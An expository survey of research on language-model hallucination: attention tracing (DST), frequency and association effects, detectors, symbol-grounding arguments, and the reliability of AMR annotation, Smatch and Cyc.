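A current language model passes the vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, so "forest" can affect the vector for "trunk". A token's vector after any layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the program compares the hidden state of the prompt's last token with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the closest matches become the most probable next tokens.

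DST makes the same comparison after every layer instead of only the last. If $h^\ell$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt after layer $\ell$, and $U_v$ is the stored vector for the word $v$, the score of $v$ is

$$s^\ell(v) = U_v \cdot h^\ell.$$

The $K$ words with the highest scores are the "concepts" for that layer. Bhatia and colleagues keep $K$ small enough for a person to read the result but large enough to include the right answer and the main wrong one, so they need the answer key to set up the method.

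Next, DST draws arrows between the concepts. For each concept $v$, it finds the position $p(v)$ in the prompt whose hidden state gives $v$ the highest score. It replaces the token there with an unrelated one, runs the model again and records how much the probability of another concept $w$ falls:

$$\Omega^\ell(v \Rightarrow w) = P(w \mid \text{prompt}) - P(w \mid \text{prompt with } p(v) \text{ replaced}).$$

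Suppose the concept "car" gets most of its support from the word "trunk", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. If replacing "trunk" lowers the probability to 0.3, the arrow from "car" to "Yes" has a weight of 0.4. In the map for the forest example, a group of car-related concepts supports the wrong answer.

The formula for these weights measures something narrower than the causal support between concepts that Bhatia and colleagues describe. It uses $v$ only to choose which word to replace, so two concepts that depend most on the same word have identical outgoing arrows. Both probabilities also come from the model's final output, so the experiment shows only that a word in the prompt affects the answer. Showing that the concept "car" inside the model affects the answer would require changing that concept while leaving the prompt alone.

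The last step condenses each map into one number, the Contextual Alignment Score (CAS). The researchers divide a layer's concepts into those that fit the intended meaning and those that fit the competing one. They measure how closely each concept's vector lines up with the hidden state, using the cosine of the angle between them, $a^\ell(v)$. CAS is the share of the total that belongs to the intended meaning:

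$$\text{CAS}^\ell = \frac{\sum_{v \text{ fits context}} |a^\ell(v)|}{\sum_{\text{all } v} |a^\ell(v)|}.$$

For instance, if "river" and "water" have cosines of 0.30 and 0.20, and "money" and "finance" have 0.10 and 0.05, CAS is 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. Bhatia and colleagues define "semantic inversion" as the point where CAS first drops below 0.8, so these figures would count as an inversion even though the river sense still scores much higher than the money sense. Using absolute values is also odd, because a concept that points directly away from the hidden state counts as much as one that points directly toward it.

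They illustrate the score with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that treated "bank" as a financial institution although the prompt mentioned a river. The map centred on "river" and "water" at layer 15, but on "money" and "finance" at layers 23 and 27.

Across the test examples, a higher CAS at the final layer went with fewer errors (a correlation of −0.863). The score and the answer should agree, because the model calculates its answer directly from the final hidden state. An early-layer score that predicted the answer would be stronger evidence of drift. CAS also can't be used to flag likely errors on ordinary questions, because calculating it requires knowing the intended meaning.

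### A language model as judge

Bhatia and colleagues tested DST on four models with 135 million to about one billion parameters (adjustable weights), using 750 examples per model. They turned the output of DST and nine other methods into short written explanations of the model's answer. A language model then rated how faithful each explanation was, meaning how well it identified what caused the answer.

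DST averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next best method, causal tracing, which alters internal states and measures the effect on the output, averaged 0.59. A method that reads off the top words at each layer without drawing arrows scored 0.49. Four methods that only rank the prompt's words by influence scored between 0.23 and 0.37. On HALoGEN, a separate hallucination benchmark, DST scored 0.66 for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 0.79 for one with 9 billion. The next best methods scored 0.56 and 0.59, respectively.

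The judge saw the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the explanation, but none of the model's internal states. It could therefore assess whether an explanation was plausible, but not whether it was true. Bhatia and colleagues checked the ratings with what they call a small, informal human study and with a panel of five language models, which agreed closely with one another. That agreement doesn't show that the explanations were true, because the panel didn't see the internal states either.

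One example suggests that the judge sometimes scores explanations by the wrong criterion. A prompt stated that the capital of Chad had just been renamed Canberra and asked whether it was now called Canberra. The model said "No." The explanation cited real-world geography, which looks like a good account of why a model would say no, yet the judge gave it 2.15 out of 10 and human raters gave it 3.30. They may have been looking for an explanation that named the cue that should have controlled the answer instead of the one that did.

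### A rival explanation based on timing

The test examples come from *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024), which explains the same errors differently. Its questions involve ambiguous words, renamed capitals and the gender of people in various professions. Inserting up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia sharply reduced accuracy on all three kinds of question.

Lepori and colleagues propose that a model must finish interpreting "bank" in an early layer, before the tokens of the question copy information from it. If unrelated text delays the interpretation, those tokens will copy an incomplete one. In a model with 9 billion parameters, they found that blocking attention to the unrelated sentences in the early layers raised accuracy, while blocking attention to the helpful cue lowered it. Neither change made much difference in the second half of the layers.

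The two explanations are compatible. Training associations could determine the default sense of "bank", while timing determines whether the context corrects it soon enough. But in the timing experiments, removing irrelevant text fixed answers without changing any association, so association strength alone can't explain the errors. Bhatia and colleagues also don't report how often the competing words co-occur in training text, so DST by itself doesn't establish that co-occurrence caused the drift.

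### How training frequency predicts errors

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) cites two 2023 studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, which found that models are less accurate about entities that appear less often in the training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared errors with counts of short word sequences in a model's training text. Prompts made of more common sequences led to fewer hallucinations on average, but the counts alone were noisy and weak predictors. They helped somewhat when combined with the probabilities the model gave its own output.

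One fact can affect how a model recalls another, and counting how often each fact appears in the training data doesn't capture this. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The association between the country and its leader overrode the word "singer".

To isolate this effect, they trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. Each dataset contained $m$ statements of one kind and $n$ of a rarer kind, which shared most of their tokens but had different endings. After training, they counted how often the model gave the common ending to the rare beginning, and divided this by how often it gave the common ending correctly. The resulting ratio $R$ followed the formula

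$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to $R$ as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The same pattern held when the distinguishing part was a smaller fraction of the sentence. "Singer" is one token out of seven in the North Korea prompt, and "forest" is similarly outnumbered in the trunk example.

The random sequences contained no false statements, so an imbalance in frequency was enough to cause the errors. But the formula can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit while $R$ can't go far above 1 if the model recalls the common statements well. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models made more of these errors, but they trained the models on small artificial datasets, so the finding may not extend to commercial models trained on far more varied text.

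The researchers also devised a remedy that needs no formal record. It hides words in the prompt, measures how the next-token probabilities change, and increases the influence of words that the model would otherwise underweight. This raised factuality by 13.1% to 27.9% on three tests.

### When the model knows both facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested much stronger models. Each of their 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The error rates were:

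| Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.1% |

(Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low rates may not be comparable with the others.)

Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both of these questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models made no errors in six of the eight combinations of model and setting, and the worst error rate was 3.4%. This is encouraging for systems that supply facts from a database, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the profiles with the same facts in ordinary prose, so the benefit may come from having the facts in the prompt, whatever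 their format.

A set of 500 everyday questions shows that models can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the facts they need. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because they have learned to associate short distances with walking. On questions like this, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

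Hu and colleagues tested whether models are biased towards famous names, measuring fame by the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers conclude that the harmful associations are more specific, such as a link between one scientist and a particular award. They reach this conclusion partly by elimination, since they could not inspect the training data.

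Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested these specific associations in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In their main example, the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The record label fits both men, but the clue about the All-Stars rules out Clapton. The model chose Clapton anyway, perhaps because it associates the label more strongly with him.

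They describe the choice as a competition between two "keys", associations that lead to the right answer ($k_r$) or the wrong one ($k_w$). Under simplifying assumptions, the odds of the right answer given a question $x$ are proportional to

$$\frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}.$$

The first ratio compares how common the two associations are in the training data, and the second compares how strongly the wording of the question is linked to each. A label that favours Clapton can therefore outweigh a clue that favours Stewart.

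The best evidence comes from an experiment with 50 pairs of fictional people. Tong and colleagues trained three existing models further, varying how often the new text repeated one fact about each person. As the imbalance grew from none to its maximum, the models' preference for the person who appeared more often with that fact rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3. The result is causal because the researchers controlled the frequencies. However, the effect varied about tenfold between models, and the extra training changed only their last four layers.

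Strong associations can support correct answers as well as wrong ones. Tong and colleagues neutralized single phrases, such as the name of an award, by replacing their vectors with an average vector. This shifted the model's preference by an average of 0.453 when its original answer was wrong and 0.500 when it was right. However, two phrases pulled in opposite directions more often in wrong answers (19.3% of pairs) than in right ones (13.7%).

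### Features for known and unknown names

A model could avoid some of these errors if it tracked which facts it can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that some models do this for names. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a list of thousands. One feature in Gemma 2 became active on names the model could recall facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and another on names it couldn't, such as "Michael Joordan". Both features responded this way to the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs.

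The researchers then changed the features directly, an intervention that DST lacks. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and even one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models. The "unknown" feature appears to work by suppressing the attention steps that normally fetch facts about a name.

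More recent work has looked for features tied to particular mistakes. *HalluSAE* (2026) links two features to replacing one number with another and two more to replacing one entity with another. Such features are closer to what the Clapton example requires, because a feature for known names doesn't help when the model knows both musicians.

Hu and colleagues found that general detectors also perform poorly on these errors. On the scientist questions, three methods that look for errors in the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tong and colleagues removed the most influential phrase and checked whether the model's answer changed. This method reached 0.91 on the questions for which the model had learned the facts.

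### Wrong details in the right neighbourhood

An embedding model converts sentences into vectors, placing sentences with similar content close together. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Marín (2026) asks whether one can recognize a false answer from where its vector lies relative to those of other sentences. Marín measures the direction from a question's vector to its answer's vector and compares it with the average direction for answers known to be good.

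The method works well when an answer brings in foreign material. It scored an AUROC of 0.958 on 142 answers from Marín's own study, which contained invented institutions, mechanisms and the like. It failed on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true answers and common misconceptions, where it scored 0.535, with a confidence interval of 0.473 to 0.600 that includes chance (0.5).

Marín explains this by the distributional hypothesis. "Sydney" and "Canberra" occur in similar contexts, so the vector for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" should be very close to the vector for the true sentence. The vector mostly encodes the topic, the grammar and the type of answer, and a wrong detail of this kind changes none of them.

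A different classifier trained on the same vectors scored 0.731, but Marín attributes this to the style of the answers. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than false ones, and the classifier had apparently learned to recognize how the test's writers phrased each kind.

Marín calls such errors "geometrically invisible by construction", which goes too far. Marín acknowledges that the study doesn't prove this, and the confidence interval is consistent with a weak signal. The study also uses vectors from separate embedding models rather than the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which may contain more information. The result does show that closeness in meaning is a poor test of truth. If the database contained a triple naming Canberra as the capital, checking the wrong answer against it would expose the error. When Hu and colleagues gave a fact-checking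 program the profiles of both scientists, it scored 0.987 on answers that the hidden-state detectors could barely classify.

### Are current models more than co-occurrence models?

Many researchers would object that none of this fairly describes a modern model. A table of word pairs has no feature for "a name I know facts about", and it can't apply one feature to both films and basketball players. *From Architecture to Output* reports that in experiments between 2021 and 2024, models often followed the context when it contradicted their training, though how often depended on the model and the evidence. Even in Tong and colleagues' experiments, the models often answered correctly despite strong associations.

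This objection is right about what models compute, but the problem remains. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found came from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and they still affected refusals after chat training. A model can therefore learn structured representations from word statistics, and the same network can contain both a useful abstract feature and a misleading link between Clapton and a record label. Structured representations can also cause errors, as when the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

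Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of having it imitate text, is harder to assess. Developers use it to train models to reason at length before answering. In the table above, more thinking cut errors by roughly three-quarters for Claude and DeepSeek, which suggests that a model can often overcome a misleading association if it works through the clues. More thinking barely helped GPT, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. These comparisons vary how much a model reasons, not whether it had reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence of what reinforcement learning does.

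DST adds little on this point because Bhatia and colleagues traced no model larger than 9 billion parameters and tested none that reason at length. A better test would repeat the fictional-people experiment on two copies of the same model, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, and check whether each still favors the more frequent fact.

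## Whether formal symbols are better grounded than word statistics

A triple that names Canberra as the capital of Australia can be used to show that "Sydney" is a wrong answer, which the vector for a sentence often can't. But the classic argument about how symbols connect to the world targeted formal symbol systems, and most later arguments count equally against formal records and language models. The triple's usefulness for checking answers therefore doesn't show that it has a connection to the real city that the vector lacks.

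### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a symbol could have meaning within a system and not only for the people who interpret it. He was criticizing the theory that the mind is a symbol system. He defined such a system as having explicit rules for combining tokens by their shapes alone, and as being open to a consistent interpretation as a whole. A thermostat doesn't qualify because, although an observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no expression of that rule. First-order logic meets the definition, as does a knowledge graph with inference rules.

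Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would just lead you to more Chinese words. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar position, but they could draw on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks someone learning Chinese as a first language, with neither to draw on, could never succeed.

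A purely formal system is like the first-language learner. A knowledge graph might record that a mayor is an official and that an official is a person, but each new triple only links symbols to other symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the same point about first-order logic.

An interpretation in formal semantics assigns a man to "johnson" and a city to "london", but this does not ground the symbols for a solver. A logician makes the assignment in a language she already understands, and the solver never uses it. If she swapped "london" and "paris" throughout the formulas, the solver would derive the same conclusions with the names swapped. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar objection to the idea that relations between symbols are enough for meaning. Indefinitely many networks of symbols are internally coherent, so something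 outside the network must determine which of them fits our world.

Harnad's solution starts with perception. A person learns from experience to recognize horses and stripes, and attaches a name to each. A definition can then combine the names:

$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes}$$

Someone who has never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognize one. Most symbols can therefore get their connection to the world from a smaller set of other symbols. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a graph and looks for a minimal set of words from which a reader could learn all the rest through definitions.

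Harnad proposed that a neural network could learn to recognize horses. He thought networks could connect names to objects but couldn't combine the names into statements, while formal systems had the opposite problem. In his original argument, then, the networks were better grounded than the formal systems. This doesn't help a language model that learns only from text, because Harnad's networks would have learned from sensory images of the things they named.

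### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

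Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that nobody could reconstruct those intentions from the form of the messages alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate one of two castaways from the patterns in their messages. They predicted that it would give itself away when the other castaway asked about an unfamiliar object, such as a coconut catapult.

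That prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible replies to such questions, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the substitution. The remaining claim is that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, however useful they are. Because this claim doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs, better performance can't refute it, and the claim doesn't predict how often the octopus will be wrong.

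The argument applies equally to formal notation. If the castaways exchanged logical formulas instead of English, the octopus would find the patterns easier to learn and might work out which formulas follow from which, but it would be no closer to knowing what a coconut is.

### Reference through history and feedback

One reply to the octopus argument is that words refer through their history of use in a community. The theory of reference associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke holds that a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to that person. Someone who has only overheard the name "Elon Musk" can therefore use it to refer to Musk. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) describes how this might apply to a language model. Musk influenced what people wrote about him, and their writing influenced the model's vector for his name. The paper objects that such causal links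 are vague, hard to retrace and easily broken.

If this kind of history is enough for reference, a symbol in a database has it too, because the editor who typed "Boris Johnson" was already using the name to refer to him. A source mark can make that history much easier to trace than in a model's weights, but it doesn't strengthen the name's reference to Johnson.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a causal link alone isn't enough for representation. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, and smoke without fire isn't a mistake. In their view, a state must also have acquired the function of carrying the information, through evolution or learning. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

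They argue that training on human feedback can give a language model's internal states a similar function, because when people reward accurate answers, training favours states that make such answers more likely. They think this requires neither images nor a body, and support this view with a thought experiment in which implants record everything millions of people perceive and do, and a model learns to predict the recordings. That model would connect words with sights and movements, but like a language model, it would learn only from records of other people's contact with the world.

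The argument from feedback is plausible if raters check the facts. If they don't, training may favour states that make an answer look accurate, whose function would be to satisfy raters. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't imply that models will hallucinate less. A state whose function is to track something can still misrepresent it, as the neuron does. If the model's symbols refer, then "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a false statement about a real city, but the model is no less likely to produce it.

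### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. People who write that snow is white have usually seen snow, and others can ask them to justify the claim. A model learns patterns in what these people wrote, so it can produce true sentences about snow without any contact with it. If one of the model's internal states tracks a feature of the world, it does so through the work of the people who wrote the text.

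Floridi and colleagues extend this argument to models that process images and to robots, arguing that a photograph is a human-made representation and a robot only processes sensor data. This reasoning seems to imply that humans lack grounding too, since a human brain also receives nerve signals and not snow itself. Floridi and colleagues attribute the difference to experience and participation in social practices. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether a sufficiently advanced robot could have genuine grounding.

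Their account of hallucination is easier to apply. Let $h$ be a person's situation, including the question and what the person already knows. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of statements that an idealized person could draw from reliable human writing in that situation. $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of statements that people would read into the model's possible outputs. The model is sound in that situation if

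$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

A model hallucinates when its answer includes something outside the human set, which Floridi and colleagues call a failure of entailment. In their example, Alice asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination. A refusal contains no statements, so it is always sound.

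Floridi and colleagues judge output by its faithfulness to a body of writing, not by its factuality. They count it as a failure when a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna correctly answers a programming question, because the chatbot's designated content covers only Klarna's services.

"Entailment" is also a slightly misleading name, because the test compares two sets of statements and doesn't check what follows from them. "Photosynthesis needs light or soil" follows from "photosynthesis needs light", but the test would count it as a hallucination unless the idealized person had already drawn that conclusion.

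### What the category theory adds

Category theory studies objects, the arrows between them, and how those arrows combine into longer paths. Floridi and colleagues use a category whose objects are sets and whose arrows are relations. Unlike a function, a relation can connect one item to several others. This suits a language model because a person can word a question in several ways, the model can give several answers, and readers can interpret each answer in more than one way. The relations combine into a single path from the person's situation to a set of statements, so one definition covers errors at any step.

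The framework also gives a rule for ambiguous prompts. For a prompt $c$, the safe statements are those that belong to the human set in every situation that could have produced it:

$$\bigcap_{h\,:\,p(h)=c} P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

where $p(h)$ is the prompt that a person in situation $h$ would type. Suppose one person asks "When did the mayor take office?" about London and another asks it about Paris. If the two dates differ, neither is a safe answer, and a cautious model would ask which city the person means.

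Floridi and colleagues anticipate the objection that set theory could express all this. They answer that the category-theory version clarifies a debate full of loaded words such as "understanding", and that researchers can extend it, for example by adding probabilities. The gain in clarity is modest, since both formulas above use only ordinary set notation.

The definition fails under unrestricted sampling because the relations show which outputs are possible but not how likely they are. Such sampling gives every token some probability, however tiny, so every false statement is a possible output and no question would pass the test. The definition works only if the program excludes unlikely tokens, as greedy decoding does, or if researchers add the probabilities back.

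The framework also makes several assumptions:

- Each question has a definite human set to serve as the benchmark, even though people may interpret the available writing in conflicting ways.
- The model answers a single question, with no further conversation.
- Only people have an arrow representing experience of the world, and only people give the model's outputs their meaning.

The last assumption builds the philosophical conclusion into the diagram, so the diagram clearly illustrates what Floridi and colleagues believe about grounding but can't be evidence that they are right.

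They also claim that a model without grounding will inevitably hallucinate, because it can't distinguish a plausible statement from a true one. Their own definition contradicts this, since a model that always refuses would never hallucinate. They say that a retrieval system that draws its answers from a knowledge base, or checks them against one, comes close to meeting their criterion, but they still consider it ungrounded because a knowledge base is only more human content. If so, a system can be reliable without being grounded.

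### One vector for each proposition

*Language Without Propositions* argues that language models hallucinate because they represent tokens and have no proper representation of propositions. A proposition is what a sentence states and, unlike a single word, it can be true or false. Grounding every word would not be enough, because a model could still combine "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" into a false sentence. This is a good argument, and it also applies to formal records, since an editor can combine correctly identified entities in a false triple.

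The paper's remedy revives logical atomism, which Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed in the early twentieth century. It follows Wittgenstein's version, in which the truth of an atomic proposition doesn't depend on the truth of any other. Ideally, a model would store each atomic proposition as a vector perpendicular to all the others, so that a developer could change one fact without affecting the rest.

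Changing one entry in a database doesn't affect the others, but correcting one fact in a current language model can also change its answers to other questions. In an experiment that the paper cites, De Cao and colleagues corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". The correction made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

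One difficulty is that the number of atomic propositions would, by the paper's own account, far exceed the roughly 50,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary. If the vectors must be strictly perpendicular, a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 of them. Allowing them to be slightly less than perpendicular would make room for many more, but changing one fact could then disturb others again.

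Another difficulty is that simple facts often depend on one another. Wittgenstein realized that one simple statement about a quality can exclude another, as "this patch is entirely red" excludes "this patch is entirely blue". He eventually gave up the search for atomic propositions. Statements that name different people as the current mayor of London exclude one another in the same way. The paper responds that independence is an ideal for engineers to aim at, and that a higher level of the model could manage the logical connections. That level would have to detect contradictions, but the paper does not specify its design.

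The diagnosis is also too strong. The paper cites studies that found directions inside language models associated with factuality, and it discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a model's middle layers can represent propositions. The paper objects that these representations are spread over many vectors and interfere with one another. That is a reason to call them unreliable, but not to deny that they exist.

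The paper presents its proposed model as a research programme, and nobody has built one at full scale. Even a successful version would need a trustworthy source of facts, which the paper treats as a separate problem. The paper concludes that looking facts up is ineffective against hallucination, although it reports that checking a model's output one fact at a time has greatly improved accuracy.

### Accuracy without reference

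A dated triple from a BBC article gives a program a definite claim to check. The triple has exact truth conditions under the interpretation its users share, and its source mark provides evidential grounding. But the symbol "Boris Johnson" in the triple is no more connected to the man than the same name in a language model. Both are connected to him if the history of the name is enough, but neither is if the connection requires perception.

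Reducing false output doesn't seem to require connecting symbols to the things they refer to. The models that Hu and colleagues tested made few or no errors when the prompt included profiles of both scientists. The profiles supplied evidence but didn't change how the models' symbols related to the scientists. The agreement check that Kalai and colleagues tested also cut wrong answers, by making models abstain more often. Reference doesn't guarantee accuracy either. People's words refer to things if any words do, but people still fall for the question about Moses and the ark.

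Whoever creates or updates the record needs contact with the world it describes. The undated triple about Johnson became false when he left office, although nothing in the database had changed. A solver could confirm that an answer matched the entry, but only a person or an instrument with access to outside events could detect that the entry was out of date. The model and the solver don't need that access if the maintainer has it and enters the facts correctly.

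## How formal annotations are produced, and their errors

A solver or fact-checking program relies on a formal record, so an error in the record can make a false answer look verified. People can write the record by hand, parsers (programs trained on human annotations) can produce it automatically, and general language models can draft it when prompted.

### Scoring agreement between annotators

*Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu et al., 2013) introduced AMR as a language for writing down the meanings of thousands of English sentences. A person needs about 10 minutes to annotate each sentence, according to *Editor*, the Information Sciences Institute's page about its annotation software. At that rate, one person would need about eight weeks of full-time work to annotate the 1,898 test sentences in AMR 3.0, the main English collection.

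Two trained people often draw different graphs for the same sentence. The usual measure of how far they agree is Smatch, which Cai and Knight (2013) introduced. It breaks each graph into triples and counts how many the two graphs share. Suppose one annotator draws this graph for "The dog did not chase the cat":

```
(c / chase-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (d / dog)
   :ARG1 (k / cat))
```

The graph has six triples. Three give the concepts (`c` is a chasing, `d` is a dog, `k` is a cat), two give the roles (`d` does the chasing, `k` is chased), and one marks the chasing as negated. If graphs $A$ and $B$ share $M$ triples, precision is $M/|A|$ and recall is $M/|B|$. Smatch is their harmonic mean, called F1:

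$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Annotators choose their own letters for the nodes, so Smatch must first pair the nodes of one graph with those of the other, looking for the pairing that gives the most matches. *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) explains that finding the best pairing is computationally hard, so Smatch uses hill climbing, which improves a pairing step by step and can miss the best one.

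Here is how three other graphs would score against the one above:

| Meaning of the other graph | Its triples | Shared triples | Smatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog did not pursue the cat | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| The dog chased the cat | 5 | 5 | 0.91 |
| The cat did not chase the dog | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

The graph that reverses the meaning of the sentence gets the highest score, because it lacks only one triple. Replacing "chase" with a near-synonym costs more. Longer sentences hide errors even better. In a graph of 40 triples, losing the negation would still leave a score of 0.99. (The usual software also adds a triple for the top node, which I have left out. *SEMA* (2019), which proposes a rival measure, objects that this gives the top node too much weight.)

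Published agreement scores mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, report that in the original AMR project an average annotator scored 0.83 against the agreed graph for news text and 0.79 for web text. Newly trained annotators scored 0.71 against each other. *Spanish Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022) reports 0.83 to 0.89 for three pairs of annotators on 50 sentences, and cites 0.79, 0.72 and 0.83 from comparable projects.

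Some disagreements are harmless, since a sentence can have more than one reasonable graph. But Opitz and Frank note that most graphs in the AMR collections had only one annotator, so nobody has compared them with a second person's. Parsers learn the annotators' mistakes, and tests then count the same mistakes as right answers.

### What parsers get wrong

In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) ran six public parsers on the AMR 3.0 test set. The best, SPRING, from 2021, scored 0.845, and the worst scored 0.769. SPRING's score is slightly higher than the agreement between human annotators in the original project, which might suggest that automatic parsing is a solved problem.

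Parsers can reach human levels of agreement and still misrepresent many sentences. Opitz and Frank had an experienced annotator judge 800 graphs from two such parsers. A graph was acceptable if it fitted the sentence or departed from it only in a very minor way. The annotator accepted 58% of one parser's graphs and 69% of the other's on *The Little Prince*, and 62% of each parser's graphs on AMR 3.0. The annotator therefore rejected roughly a third or more of the graphs, although a second judge might have drawn the line elsewhere.

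In one example, the narrator of *The Little Prince* asks readers to imagine his amazement when an odd little voice woke him. The parser left out the waking and made the voice the cause of the amazement, but its graph still scored 0.88. Two other graphs were acceptable but scored only 0.2, because they used a general sense of "look" where the human annotator had chosen a more specific one.

Small errors can also reverse a sentence's meaning. One parser, given a negated clause about a country destabilizing, dropped the negation and made the country the cause of the instability instead of the thing that became unstable. A fact-checking program that relied on the resulting graph would approve a false claim and reject the true one.

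Smatch detects large differences in quality. When Opitz and Frank added an older parser that scored more than 20 points lower, Smatch ranked it correctly against the newer ones. But between two strong parsers, Smatch agreed with the annotator's preference only 70% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The way researchers average the score can also hide errors. Most papers pool the triples from all sentences, which gives long sentences more weight. "The bird sings" has three triples, but "Jon Bon Jovi sings" has eight, because AMR uses a separate triple for each part of a name. A parser can therefore raise its score more by copying a name correctly than by getting the main event right.

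If a program could flag a parser's bad graphs, a person could check only those. Kumar and colleagues tested a method similar to the agreement check for chatbots. The parser produces several candidate graphs for each sentence, and the program treats disagreement among them as a warning. They scored the warnings on a scale where 1 means discarding the worst graphs first and 0 means discarding graphs at random. The SPRING parser did best, with an average of 0.265. Another parser scored below zero when it produced ten candidates, which is worse than discarding graphs at random. The method can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it would still miss many bad graphs.

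### Cyc

Cyc is the largest attempt to build a formal record of common sense by hand. It was meant to record what people know without being told, such as that a person can't be in two places at once, whereas AMR records the meaning of a sentence. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and his company Cycorp took it over in the 1990s.

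Trained staff wrote Cyc's entries in CycL, a logical language that can express more than first-order logic. In 1986 Lenat estimated that building it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the late 2010s, Cyc had roughly 25 million assertions about 1.5 million terms, and its staff had spent well over 1,000 person-years on it.

Cyc could combine many entries in a chain of reasoning and show each step. Its developers also annotated context thoroughly, dividing the entries into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, so that one could state that Dracula is a vampire while another stated that vampires don't exist. At the Cleveland Clinic, researchers used Cyc to turn questions about groups of patients into precise database queries.

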